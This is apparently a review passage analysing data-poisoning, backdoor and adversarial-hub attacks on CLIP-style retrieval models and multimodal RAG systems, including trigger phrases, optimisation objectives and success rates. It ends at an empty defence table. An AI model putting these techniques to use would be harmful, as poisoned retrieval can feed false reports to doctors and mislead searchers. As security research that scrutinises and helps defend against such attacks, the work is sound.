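The table gives the main results and the results for versions of the attack that leave out one of its two parts, all in per cent. The single-photograph columns show how often the model gave the photograph the intended wrong label. The other columns show Hit@1 for searches containing the trigger word "zx" or the trigger sentence "Please return high-quality results."

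| Poisoned captions | One photo, CC3M | One photo, YFCC | Word, CC3M | Word, YFCC | Sentence, CC3M | Sentence, YFCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Simpler baseline | 62.50 | 66.67 | 72.13 | 50.47 | 64.41 | 67.04 |
| Generated from random captions | 87.50 | 83.33 | 65.26 | 53.14 | 78.91 | 69.13 |
| Selected, none generated | 83.33 | 79.17 | 81.32 | 61.97 | 91.34 | 73.27 |
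| Selected and generated | 95.83 | 91.67 | 92.66 | 70.62 | 98.68 | 79.10 |

For single photographs, the baseline is Yang and colleagues' method. For triggers, the baseline adds the trigger to randomly chosen training captions.

For single photographs on CC3M, the paper's text swaps the 87.50 and 83.33 given in its table. This report uses the table's values, which put the two versions in the same order as the YFCC results.

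Combining selection and generation gave the best result in every column. For triggers, selection alone always beat generation alone, and generating from random captions did worse than the baseline for the word trigger on CC3M. For single photographs, generation alone beat selection alone by only one photograph on each dataset.

### One photograph with the wrong label

On CC3M, Yao and colleagues' attack produced the intended wrong label for 23 of 24 photographs, compared with 15 for Yang and colleagues' method. On YFCC, the counts were 22 and 16. If the photographs are independent trials, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for CC3M and 0.07 for YFCC. They may not be independent, because all 24 could have been in the same training run. The improvement is probably real, since it appears on both datasets, but its size is uncertain.

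The victim models were also weak. Without poison, the CC3M model labelled 33.4% of ordinary test pictures correctly and the YFCC model 11.0%. The attack lowered these figures to 32.2% and 9.0%. Yao and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, but the YFCC model lost almost a fifth of its accuracy. Some of that loss may be chance, since the CC3M model with the sentence trigger scored 34.7%, higher than without poison.

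More importantly, this test measures classification, and a photograph of an aeroplane can get the label "zebra" without outranking real zebras in a search. Yao and colleagues name search as one of this attack's aims but report no search results for it, so their experiments don't show whether better captions would move an aeroplane up an ordinary search for sheep.

The test may also favour their captions. If the phrases that represent the classes resemble the stock phrases used to produce *Z*, captions chosen for closeness to *Z* have an advantage in classification. That advantage may not carry over to image search, where people rarely type phrases like "a photo of a zebra".

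### A trigger in the query

Yao and colleagues did measure search performance for the trigger attacks. They poisoned the word trigger with 20 boat photographs, each paired with five captions about other subjects, and the sentence trigger with 50 boat photographs. They then added the trigger to COCO captions and searched a collection with 25 photographs per class. The sentence trigger's higher Hit@1 may come from more poison rather than a better trigger.

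On CC3M with ToxicTextCLIP, a boat came first for 92.66% of queries with the trigger word and 98.68% of those with the trigger sentence, compared with 72.13% and 64.41% for the baselines. The gap nearly disappeared in the first ten results, which included a boat for every query with ToxicTextCLIP and for 98.44% and 96.05% with the baselines. Better captions mostly affected whether a boat came first, so they would matter less to an attacker who only wants one among the first ten results.

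Most of the hit rates fit a test of 531 queries. If so, the unpoisoned model ranked a boat first for two of them. The paper gives the same three baseline hit rates, to the second decimal, for the clean CC3M and YFCC models. Two models of such different accuracy are unlikely to match so exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other. Such an error would make little difference when the poisoned models score above 70%. A bigger problem is that the paper gives no scores for searches without the trigger, only classification accuracy, so there is little evidence that ordinary searches kept working.

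It isn't obvious why the choice of caption matters, since the attack is supposed to depend on the trigger. Yao and colleagues argue that the captions should be diverse and unrelated to boats, so that the trigger is the only thing they have in common. But the baseline's random captions are diverse too, and very few of them can be about boats. The generated sentences may also help because they look more like the plain English of the COCO queries than raw web captions do. That can't be the whole explanation, because selected web captions also beat the baseline without any rewriting. Fluent text can even harm an attack. When Zhang and colleagues used sentences by ChatGPT to plant their "flower" trigger, the trigger almost stopped working.

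The trigger sentence could also override the rest of a prompt when the model was used to guide drawing. Yao and colleagues used CLIPDraw, a program that draws pictures to match a text as measured by CLIP, and asked for a photo of a cat followed by the trigger sentence. When the drawing guided by the poisoned model was scored against "cat" and "boat", "boat" received a 100% share, compared with 13.59% for the clean model. This test used a single prompt, so it only illustrates the effect.

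### Attempts by other groups

Two later groups rebuilt ToxicTextCLIP and got very different results. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 93.1% without a defence. In a separate control, removing all the poisoned pairs lowered the rate to 1.55%, which is good evidence that the poison caused the effect.

They also found that the false pairs were easy to detect. A simple filter for low CLIP similarity between image and caption flagged 93.67% of them, along with 4.12% of the clean pairs. Careful writing can make a caption look natural by itself, but the caption still doesn't match its image, as when a fluent description of zebras on grassland is paired with a picture of an aeroplane.

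Xiang and colleagues had much less success. They started from OpenAI's trained CLIP instead of training from scratch, and the trigger put a target item in the first five results for only 7.5% of queries. Doubling the poisoning rate to 0.2% and the number of training passes to ten raised this to 21.5%. Yao and colleagues had reported at least 98.87% on CC3M. When Xiang and colleagues added the trigger to 200 COCO queries, using the model trained at the lower poisoning rate, Hit@1 didn't change and Hit@5 rose by half a percentage point.

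Their results on caption choice are also mixed. With the stronger settings, replacing their usual CLIP-based selection with a keyword search cut Hit@5 from 21.5% to 1.0%, which suggests caption choice matters a lot. But giving the CLIP-based selection a larger pool of candidates also cut Hit@5, to 2.5%, when a larger pool should help if the selection rule works as intended. These appear to be single training runs, so chance could account for some of the differences.

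CLIP's original training may make the model harder to mislead with a few captions, but it can't be the only reason for the failure, because Yang and colleagues successfully attacked the same pre-trained model with ordinary mismatched pairs. The rebuilt attack may also differ in detail from the original. Until someone runs the same code on both kinds of model, we can't assume that the scores above 90% extend beyond small models trained from scratch.

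### Poisoning images and captions together

Yao and colleagues also combined their ToxicTextCLIP captions with two existing image attacks. MetaPoison, which hides features of one class in images of another without changing their labels, succeeded 27.45% of the time by itself and 35.19% with the captions. Adding the captions to Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard-patch backdoor raised Hit@1 from 79.27% to 85.73% and Hit@10 from 97.74% to 99.35%.

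They describe the second result as a synergy between the two modalities. To show that, the experiment would need a version with poisoned captions and no image attack, and neither test has one. If *A* is the success rate, the interaction is

$$A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{image}}-A_{\text{text}}+A_{\text{neither}}$$

A positive value means that the two attacks together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Assuming that an unpoisoned model never makes the intended mistake, the value in the first test is 7.74 percentage points minus the success rate of the captions alone, so it is positive only if the captions alone succeed less than 7.74% of the time. They succeeded 95.83% of the time in the main experiment on CC3M, but that rate can't apply to the first test, because it would mean that adding the image attack made the captions far less effective. The two experiments must have used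 different conditions.

The second test is easier to explain without synergy between the patch and the words. The original backdoor already pairs the patched pictures with false captions, since a contrastive model can't learn a link to the wrong class without them. ToxicTextCLIP replaces those captions with better ones, which alone can account for the gain of 6.46 points in Hit@1, much like the gains over the baselines for text triggers.

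## Can a poisoned model return chosen text for an image?

People also search with pictures. A shopper might photograph a lamp to find its product description, and a doctor might use an X-ray to find reports on similar ones. The sheep experiments and the work on text triggers by Yao and colleagues covered only written queries that return pictures. The main evidence on picture queries that return text comes from BadCM, which Zhang and colleagues tested in both directions.

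### Hiding the trigger in the parts that matter

BadCM hides its trigger in the parts of a picture that the caption describes, or in the words that describe the picture. A retrieval model relies on these parts to match pictures with text, so it should learn a trigger there easily. Changing them also makes the real content harder to learn, which makes the model rely more on the trigger.

To find the important parts of a picture, an object detector first outlines the things in it. A program then covers them one at a time and uses a public CLIP model to measure how well the rest of the picture still fits the caption. The score of a region *v* is

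$$\text{importance}(v)=1-\cos(I_{\setminus v},T)$$

where *I*<sub>∖*v*</sub> is the vector of the picture with that region covered and *T* is the vector of the caption. Suppose a photo with the caption "a lamb on the grass" has a similarity of 0.12 when the lamb is covered and 0.24 when a fence post is covered. The lamb scores 0.88 and the post 0.76. The program does the same with words, masking each one and comparing the remaining sentence with the picture.

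BadCM uses the set of regions with the highest total score that covers at most 30% of the picture. This rule can go wrong because CLIP similarities are low, so even an unimportant region gets a high score. If the lamb fills 25% of the picture and three fence posts fill 9% each, the rule picks the posts, whose scores total 2.28. Scoring each region by how much the similarity drops when it is covered would avoid this. The paper's examples show sensible regions, so the flaw may rarely matter in practice.

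BadCM starts with a visible trigger. For an image, it pastes a patch onto a copy, then trains a generator to make faint changes to the original so that the original's CLIP vector resembles the copy's. For a sentence, it replaces the important words in a copy with a rare word, then looks for ordinary substitute words that bring the original sentence's vector close to the copy's.

Some of the substitutes that Zhang and colleagues call synonyms differ in meaning from the original words. In one example, "animal" becomes "bull" and "field" becomes "courtyard", and in another, a skateboard becomes a snowboard. Some of the change in the search results could therefore come from the new meaning rather than the backdoor.

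An attacker targeting image-to-text retrieval can post a doctored picture online and wait for somebody to search with it. Text-to-image retrieval is harder to exploit this way because people write their own queries and are unlikely to hit on the right combination of substitute words by chance.

### Models, data and poison

The attack targeted three retrieval models that learn from class labels: Deep Supervised Cross-Modal Retrieval (DSCMR), Adversarial Cross-Modal Retrieval (ACMR) and Deep Cross-Modal Hashing (DCMH). Like CLIP, they map images and texts into a common space.

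The three datasets were COCO, with one caption per picture and 80 labels; IAPR-TC, with 20,000 image-text pairs and 255 labels; and a subset of NUS-WIDE covering its 21 most common concepts, with lists of tags as texts. Zhang and colleagues left NUS-WIDE out of the text-query tests, presumably because its texts are not sentences.

They poisoned 5% of the training examples by adding the trigger to either the image or the text and changing the label to a target, such as "car". After training, a picture with the trigger should return texts labelled "car", and a sentence with the trigger should return pictures labelled "car". They averaged the results over five randomly chosen target labels.

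The main results seem to come from DSCMR alone, since the clean model's accuracy on NUS-WIDE matches the accuracy reported for DSCMR elsewhere in the paper. ACMR and DCMH appear only in an additional test on NUS-WIDE, apparently with image queries.

### Targeted mean average precision

BadCM's success measure is targeted mean average precision, or t-MAP. *Mean average precision* is a standard score for ranked lists. *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (2020) defined the targeted version, which scores the list as if the attacker's label were the correct one. In its usual form, the score for one query is

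$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(k)\,r(k)$$

Here *n* is the length of the list, and *r*(*k*) is 1 if result *k* has the target label and 0 otherwise. *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* results that have the target label, and *R* is the number of results in the list with that label. Averaging over all queries gives t-MAP.

Suppose an image query returns five captions, and those in places 1, 3 and 4 have the label "car". The values of *P*(*k*) at those places are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is their average, 0.81. The BadCM tables show this score multiplied by 100.

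Unlike Hit@K, t-MAP depends on the position of every target item in the list. It can still make an attack look more effective than it is, because a list with only one car caption gets the full score of 1 if that caption comes first. A t-MAP of 72 also does not mean that 72% of the queries succeeded. Zhang and colleagues calculated it over the first 5,000 results, far more than anyone looks at, and they don't report how often a target item came first.

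### Which direction worked better?

BadNets, DKMB and BadCM each have an image trigger and a text trigger, one for each retrieval direction. BadNets uses a visible patch in images and a rare word such as "bb" in sentences. DKMB uses an optimised patch in images and the word "Consider" at the start of sentences. The table compares the t-MAP of all three.

| Trigger | COCO, image query | COCO, text query | IAPR-TC, image query | IAPR-TC, text query |
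|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible) | 70.00 | 77.50 | 68.49 | 74.98 |
| DKMB (visible) | 71.62 | 75.73 | 67.16 | 73.90 |
| BadCM (hidden) | 71.62 | 64.96 | 67.59 | 61.25 |

BadCM worked better with image queries than with text queries, by six to seven points on both datasets, while both visible triggers worked better with text queries, by four to eight points. Which direction is easier to attack therefore seems to depend on the trigger.

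The triggers aren't equally strong in the two modalities, and there is no obvious way to match a number of altered pixels to one strange word. Scores differ far more between triggers within a single direction than between the two directions. With image queries on COCO, scores ranged from 41.03 for another hidden trigger to 71.62, and with text queries they ranged from 43.78 for a trigger based on writing style to 77.50.

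BadCM's lower score for text may also be due to how it searches for substitute words. The search considers one word at a time and stops once the sentence is similar enough to the version with rare words. Zhang and colleagues chose this method for speed and expect a better search to strengthen the attack.

The scores also depend on the model used to prepare the triggers. Replacing CLIP with a weaker model lowered the text-query score on COCO from 64.96 to 58.99, but lowered the image-query score only from 71.62 to 70.03. The text-query drop is almost as large as the gap between the two scores with CLIP.

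The two directions can also differ because each ranks a different set of items, as in the example of four vectors on a circle. The BadCM results can't separate this effect from the effect of trigger strength.

The attacks hardly affected ordinary searches. On COCO, the clean model had a mean average precision of 88.07, compared with 87.98 after the image attack and 87.96 after the text attack. These figures average both search directions, so they could partly hide a small loss in one direction.

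### How much of the score comes from the poison?

The tables leave the clean model's targeted score blank, but it would not be zero. If a quarter of the texts in a collection have the label "person", a random ordering scores about 25 for that target. *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning* (2021) measured this baseline for image-to-image retrieval. Its clean models had a t-MAP of 14.5 to 22.2 on ImageNet.

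The weakest attacks' scores are a rough upper limit for the missing baseline, assuming that a failed attack doesn't push target items down the list. For image queries on COCO, the weakest trigger scored 41.03 and BadCM scored 71.62, so at least 30 points of BadCM's score probably come from the attack. On NUS-WIDE, the weakest trigger scored 71.37 and BadCM scored 87.36, so the lower bound is only about 16 points.

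The baseline also affects how to read the differences between target labels. Zhang and colleagues found that success varied with the label. They attributed this mainly to class size, since a model can more easily connect the trigger with a class that has many examples. But a common label also gets a higher t-MAP without any attack. Subtracting each label's clean score would show how much of the variation comes from the attack.

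Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. For what appears to be the same test on NUS-WIDE, the paper gives BadCM a score of 87.36 in one table and 85.43 in another, while the clean accuracy and the score for the visible patch are the same in both. The benefit of choosing important regions on COCO is about as small. BadCM scored 71.62, compared with 69.23 for random regions of the same size and 71.69 for changes across the whole picture. Choosing important regions seems to help more with hiding the trigger than with making it work.

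The results also vary with the victim model. In the additional test on NUS-WIDE, BadCM scored about 85 against DSCMR and between 63 and 71 against the other two models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more accurate models learn triggers better. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadCM scored 68.12 against one version of ACMR and 85.43 against one version of DSCMR, even though the two had almost the same clean accuracy (79.24 and 79.93).

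BadCM's 5% poisoning rate is about 60 times that of the sheep attack on CLIP. On NUS-WIDE, Zhang and colleagues found that success rose with the poisoning rate. The visible patch already worked well at 0.5%, which they put down to networks memorising visible triggers more easily. An attacker who wants a hidden trigger may therefore need more poison.

BadCM shows that image queries can be redirected in models trained with class labels, but its scores can't be used to predict what would happen with CLIP, which has no such labels. Training with labels pulls a doctored picture labelled "car" towards texts about cars in general, while a false pair in CLIP's training data pulls the picture towards only one caption.

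### Image queries against CLIP

Few studies have used image queries to search a collection of texts with a poisoned CLIP-style model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for practitioners, lists only two works in which poisoned images affect text, one of which is BadCM. The survey isn't exhaustive, but later work has added few such studies.

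One likely exception is *BadCLIP++*. Its main trigger is a small pattern like a QR code added to a picture, so the queries in the retrieval test described earlier were presumably images. The poisoned captions keep their original words, with a phrase about the target inserted at a random place, which makes the mismatch harder to spot. The paper reports an overall success rate of 99.99% in purely digital tests with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but the attackers also controlled the training, so that 0.3% can't be fairly compared with BadCM's 5%.

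Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. They fine-tuned CLIP on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, and tested six attacks. Pictures with the trigger got the label "banana", out of 1,000 possible labels, 60% to 99.8% of the time. A CLIP classifier works as an image-to-text search, here over 1,000 short captions. A real collection has longer and more varied captions, many of which may describe the same thing.

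The same study also tested retrieval, using captions of the target class to search a collection that contained one picture with the trigger. That picture appeared in the first ten results for 74.67% of the captions, and on average it ranked ahead of about nine in ten genuine pictures of the class. If the picture is this close to the target captions, using it as the query would probably retrieve them too. The study doesn't include that search, but it would be simple to run on a clean and a poisoned model.

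The retrieval score of 0.0001 that Xiang and colleagues found for three attacks with image triggers is weak evidence that image queries are safe. The paper doesn't make clear whether the queries were pictures or texts. If pictures had been used to search the captions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the test would have been the same as classification, where all three attacks almost always succeeded. The score also equals the chance of picking one particular item out of 10,000, the number of test pictures in CIFAR-10, so the test may have required one exact item instead of any text about the target class.

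### Medical images

Medical search is a worry because a doctor could use an X-ray to find reports on similar cases. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, attacked MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for chest X-rays. MedCLIP matches X-rays and texts by diagnosis, even if they come from different patients, so training pulls one mislabelled X-ray towards many wrong texts.

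The attack succeeded 99% of the time when 0.05% of the data was mismatched and the attacker controlled an extra training step. But Jin and colleagues measured only classification, in tests with two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. They didn't test which reports a doctored X-ray would retrieve.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do use image queries in a more recent medical study, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They made searches with X-rays and tissue images return false reports, using CLIP and two similar models. They poisoned only the searched collection, by adding doctored pictures with false reports. The system compared the query with the stored pictures and returned the report attached to the closest one, so a doctor could receive the attacker's text even when the model is clean.

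## Can results be redirected by changing only the searched collection?

The attackers behind the false X-ray reports only added items to the searched collection and did not poison the search model. The same approach works on ordinary image searches, where one altered picture can be enough. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) similarly attacked text search by adding passages.

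The attacker starts with any picture, such as an advertisement, and changes its pixels too slightly for most people to notice. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker might limit the change in each value to 4 steps up or down. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many CLIP models, has about 150,000 such values. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is the rate at which the picture's similarity to a query rises with value *i*, then moving every value by *ε* in the helpful direction raises the similarity by roughly

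$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large movement of the picture's vector.

### One picture for many wordings

Lazzaro and colleagues designed their attack, Collisio, to make one picture appear for many wordings of the same request. The attacker writes one query, collects other wordings of it in a set *S*, and looks for the altered picture

$$\tilde{x}=\underset{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{q\in S}\cos\big(f_T(q),\,f_I(\hat{x})\big)$$

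Here *x* is the original picture, *f<sub>T</sub>* and *f<sub>I</sub>* are the text and image encoders, and the condition under "arg max" means no colour value may change by more than *ε*. A program takes 100 small steps, each time adjusting every value in the direction that raises the sum. Because the text vectors don't change, this is the same as moving the picture's vector towards their average direction.

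In the toy example from the first section, the two sheep captions were at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A picture halfway between them scores 0.99 for both. It ranks above the sheep photo for the first caption (0.96) but below it for the second (1.00). Aiming a picture at the average of several captions helps when the query's wording is unknown, but doesn't guarantee first place for any given wording.

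The experiments used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k and 5,000 from COCO. In each of 500 trials, Lazzaro and colleagues chose a caption as the attacker's query and altered a random, unrelated photograph. They then searched with the other captions of the same scene, about 2,000 across all trials. These captions often mention different details, so they vary more than strict paraphrases would.

The table shows the percentage of searches in which the altered picture came first or in the first five results. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps and used only one wording. The CLIP model has a ViT-B/16 image encoder. BLIP-2 is a newer and more accurate image-text model.

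| Model and collection | First, wording known | First, wording unknown | Top five, wording known | Top five, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 100.0 | 89.2 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| CLIP, COCO | 100.0 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| BLIP-2, Flickr30k | 85.2 | 31.0 | 98.8 | 80.7 |
| BLIP-2, COCO | 67.2 | 19.9 | 85.4 | 48.0 |

Even without an attack, CLIP ranks the correct photograph first for only 61.2% of Flickr30k captions, so the altered picture ranked first more often than the correct one normally does. BLIP-2 ranks the correct photograph first for 85.1%. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 aligns images and texts more tightly, so small changes in wording matter more. Doubling the limit to 8 steps raised the share of unknown wordings for which BLIP-2 ranked the altered picture first on Flickr30k from 31.0% to 49.0%.

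### How much do the extra wordings help?

To get extra wordings, Lazzaro and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms, asking a language model for paraphrases, and having a model caption the first result or the first five that the working engine returned for their query. The table gives first-place rates, in per cent, on Flickr30k with the 4-step limit.

| Source of extra wordings | CLIP, 15 added | BLIP-2, 1 added | BLIP-2, 15 added |
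|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Synonyms | 89.1 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Language model | 91.0 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Captions of the first result | 88.8 | 38.6 | 24.3 |
| Captions of the first five results | 94.0 | 37.0 | 29.1 |

Paraphrases written without access to the engine add at most about two percentage points. Collisio succeeds against CLIP with unknown wordings mostly because a picture aimed at one caption is already close to other captions of the same scene. Captions of the engine's own results help more, but an attacker can get them only by using the engine.

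Adding wordings does not always help in Lazzaro and colleagues' own results, although they say it does. Adding fifteen captions of the first result lowered BLIP-2's rate from 31.0% to 24.3%, probably because the captions describe details of the retrieved photograph that are unrelated to the query. The rate fell to 8.0% when the researchers added ten randomly chosen captions of the first five results instead of those closest to the query.

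Not knowing how the engine scores its results was a bigger obstacle. In one test, the attacker planned for cosine similarity, but the engine used BLIP-2's image-text matching score. With one wording and the 4-step limit, the altered picture came first for only 4.7% of the unknown wordings on Flickr30k, though it was in the first five for 71.8%.

Collisio also slightly affected unrelated searches. With the 8-step limit, a single altered picture reduced how often CLIP ranked the correct photograph first in other Flickr30k searches, from 61.1% to 58.3%. Lazzaro and colleagues don't consider this drop substantial, but if they searched with all five captions of each photograph, it amounts to about 140 of 5,000 captions, which is a lot for a picture aimed at one request. With BLIP-2, the drop was only 0.1 percentage points.

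### One picture for nearly every query

Some items in a collection, called hubs, happen to lie close to many unrelated queries. In their work on adversarial hubness, Zhang and colleagues made hubs deliberately. They averaged the vectors of 100 randomly chosen COCO captions, then altered a random photograph to bring its vector as close as possible to that average. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 steps, twice Collisio's larger limit, and repeated the attack 100 times for each model.

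They tested each hub with 25,000 captions on a collection of 5,000 photographs. With ImageBind, a model that puts images, text, sound and other kinds of data in one space, the hub was the top result for 85.1% of the captions on average. In one comparison, it was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most frequent natural hub. When the limit was halved to 8 steps, the average was still 62.8%.

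The geometry of the captions explains why one picture can do this. Let *c* be the average of *N* caption vectors of length 1. The average similarity between the captions and the direction of *c* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\frac{T_k\cdot c}{\|c\|}=\|c\|=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k}T_j\cdot T_k}$$

The last expression is the square root of the average similarity between two captions. Zhang and colleagues measured that similarity as 0.219 in ImageBind, which gives 0.47, close to the 0.454 they report for the centre. Genuine photographs have an average similarity of 0.311 to their own captions. The altered picture reached 0.392 with captions in general, so it scored higher than most correct photographs without resembling any particular query.

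The modality gap affects all genuine photographs about equally, so it doesn't change ordinary rankings, but an altered picture that crosses part of the gap gains an advantage over all of them. Image-to-image searches, where the query and the collection are on the same side of the gap, support this explanation. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, an ImageBind hub ranked first for only 5.5% of the picture queries, although it ranked in the top ten for 87.7%.

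Like the sheep attack, a hub adds an unwanted result without hiding the right ones. On COCO, it cut the share of captions for which ImageBind ranked the correct photograph first from 48.4% to 10.9%. But the share with the correct photograph in the first ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one extra picture pushes everything else down by at most one place. An attacker would need to add more pictures to clear the correct results from the first ten. Lazzaro and colleagues found that adding ten pictures did more damage to the first ten results than adding one.

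### Hubs for one subject

A picture that appears in nearly every search is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for particular subjects. For each of 100 words, they averaged the captions containing it. The resulting hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with the word and in the top ten for 61.7%, but in the top ten for only 0.7% of captions overall.

The closest comparison from the training attacks is the single dog photograph on COCO, which ranked first for 1.6% of the boat captions and in the top ten for 78.4%. Neither method is clearly stronger, because the models and collections differ and the word hubs were apparently tested on the same captions used to make them.

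Zhang and colleagues also grouped the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning. Hubs made for a cluster came first for every caption in it, but also for 8.6% of all captions. An average cluster has 25 captions, and 8.6% of all 25,000 is about 2,150, so these hubs mostly appeared in searches that the attacker didn't intend to redirect.

A fairer test used hubs built from captions in other datasets and searched with matching COCO captions. Cluster hubs still came first in 72% to 97% of those searches. The change weakened general hubs much more. Those made from video captions came first for 35.8% of COCO captions, and those made from bird descriptions for 4.8%.

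### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

Knowledge of the encoder matters even more. Zhang and colleagues made hubs on three models and tested them on a fourth. The hubs came first for about 76% of captions when the target was ImageBind or a CLIP model from OpenCLIP, but ImageBind was built on that CLIP model, so the attacker effectively had a close copy of the target. Against the other two models, the hubs came first for at most 0.2% of captions. Adjusting the picture using the target's own scores also did little, and the resulting hubs came first for 0.7% to 5.0% of captions.

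Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image search published by Pinecone, which sells a vector database. The search used a proprietary variant of CLIP, so they prepared the altered pictures using a public version. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of the queries and in the top five for 31.7%. A randomly placed item in this collection of about 200 bird photographs would be in the top five about 2.5% of the time.

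The Pinecone test shows that an attacker can succeed without the exact encoder. But it used a tutorial application and a small collection, with pictures as queries, so it gives little evidence of how well the attack would work on a large commercial text-to-image search.

### From search results to a language model's answer

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using results retrieved from a collection. If the system passes on only the first result, an attacker's item that ranks first has much more influence than it would on a page of ten pictures, because the model receives no alternatives.

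The attacker's item has to succeed twice. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition: the search must return the item, and the item must then make the model give the attacker's answer. They attacked systems that store document pages as pictures, and adjusted a single page to satisfy both conditions by minimising

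$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\mathcal{L}_G$$

The first term measures failure to get the page retrieved, the second measures failure to change the answer, and the attacker weights them with *λ<sub>R</sub>* and *λ<sub>G</sub>*. An attacker with full knowledge of both models could use one page to disrupt answers to a chosen question or to questions in general. Without that knowledge, only attacks on chosen questions worked.

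In *MM-POISONRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) inserted false picture-and-text entries aimed at particular questions. They report success rates of up to 56% for an attacker with restricted access. The same entries worked with four retrieval models without further adjustment.

Their second attack used a single entry to ruin the answers to all questions, reducing accuracy to 0%. Ruining an answer is easier than making the system give a chosen one, because any wrong answer is enough.

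In both of these attacks, the false information can reach the model as text. *Hidden in the Metadata* used text alone and reports success rates of up to 91%. Such attacks become ineffective if the system doesn't pass the stored text to the language model. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the falsehood in the picture itself. For instance, an attacker could edit only the foot in a picture of a rooster to make the model give the wrong number of toes.

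The attacker uses one model to plan the edit and a second to make it, then uses the first to check that the new picture supports the false answer. The attacker doesn't need to know the encoder, because the edited picture is still recognisably a rooster and any reasonable search engine should return it for a question about roosters.

Liang and colleagues tested 1,260 such pictures in collections of up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. In the largest collections, searches in a shared embedding space ranked the edited picture first for 67% to 88% of the questions, depending on the encoder. Six language models given the edited picture produced the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average. Both steps succeeded in 40% to 65% of cases, including those from systems that search by machine-written captions.

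Retrieval and answering seem to be nearly independent steps. Among the searches in a shared embedding space, the lowest retrieval rate on the largest COCO collection was 66.75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer for 69.5% of the edited pictures. Multiplying the two rates gives 46.4%, and the lowest combined rate for that model with these searches was 46.35%.

Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, the edited picture changed its answer to the one the attacker wanted 62.4% of the time. Colour edits worked 86.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for layout edits. In a smaller test, giving the models three pictures instead of one lowered the attack's average success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%.

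These rates probably overstate the attack's success. The edited pictures were added to collections of unrelated photographs, apparently without their originals. A real encyclopedia would have other pictures of roosters, any of which could rank first. With CLIP on COCO, the retrieval rate also fell as the collection grew, from 88.65% among 1,000 items to 66.75% among 30,000. Liang and colleagues counted only the 73% of attempted edits that passed their check, although an attacker could retry the others.

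Some evidence also comes from commercial products, though it concerns text. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which one crafted document made Microsoft 365 Copilot answer questions with false facts.

### How does this compare with poisoning the training data?

The table compares the sheep attack and similar training attacks with a picture altered for a known encoder.

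| | Poisoned training pairs | Altered picture in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data, before training | Searched collection, at any time |
| Knowledge of the encoder | Not needed | The encoder or a close copy |
| After the owner deletes the poison | The trained model stays poisoned | The old rankings return |
| Unseen queries | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen items | Yes, in class attacks and backdoors | No |

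Adding pictures to the searched collection is usually easier than poisoning the training data, since many shops and social networks accept uploads. The attacker can also see at once whether the attack works, whereas poisoned training pairs have no effect until somebody trains a model on them. Edited pictures such as those in *Vis-Poison* need neither training access nor knowledge of the encoder, but each one works only for questions about what it shows.

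The two attacks differ most in how well deletion works. Habler and colleagues suggest that an owner who finds a hub remove it, isolate it or push it down the rankings. Removal restores the previous order because the encoders never changed, although the attacker can upload another copy. Deleting 125 false pairs from a dataset does not repair a model that has already learned from them. Even further training on clean data may not help, as *BadCLIP++* showed with its trigger.

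Replacing the encoder should also stop most altered pictures, because hubs rarely worked on unrelated models. But if the owner trains the replacement on the same poisoned dataset, the false link comes back.

Both methods reach queries that the attacker has never seen. Only training attacks can change the position of items that the attacker has never handled, and not all of them do. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a backdoored image encoder that moves any picture with the trigger towards the target concept, whatever else the picture shows. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, expect their attack on a single photograph to have only a local influence.

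An attacker who wants to promote a hundred advertisements by changing only the collection has to alter and upload all hundred. With a poisoned model, new pictures that belong to the attacker's chosen class or contain the trigger are promoted automatically in every collection that uses the model. An altered picture can also work in other search engines, but only if somebody uploads it to each one and the engine uses the same encoder or a closely related one.

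## Which defences restore the rankings?

Yang and colleagues tried two simple defences against the sheep attack, one that removes suspicious pairs before training and one that repairs the model afterwards. The table gives their results for sheep captions on Flickr-PASCAL. The last row shows the original CLIP model, which never trained on the poisoned data.

| Model | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
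|---|---|---|---|---|
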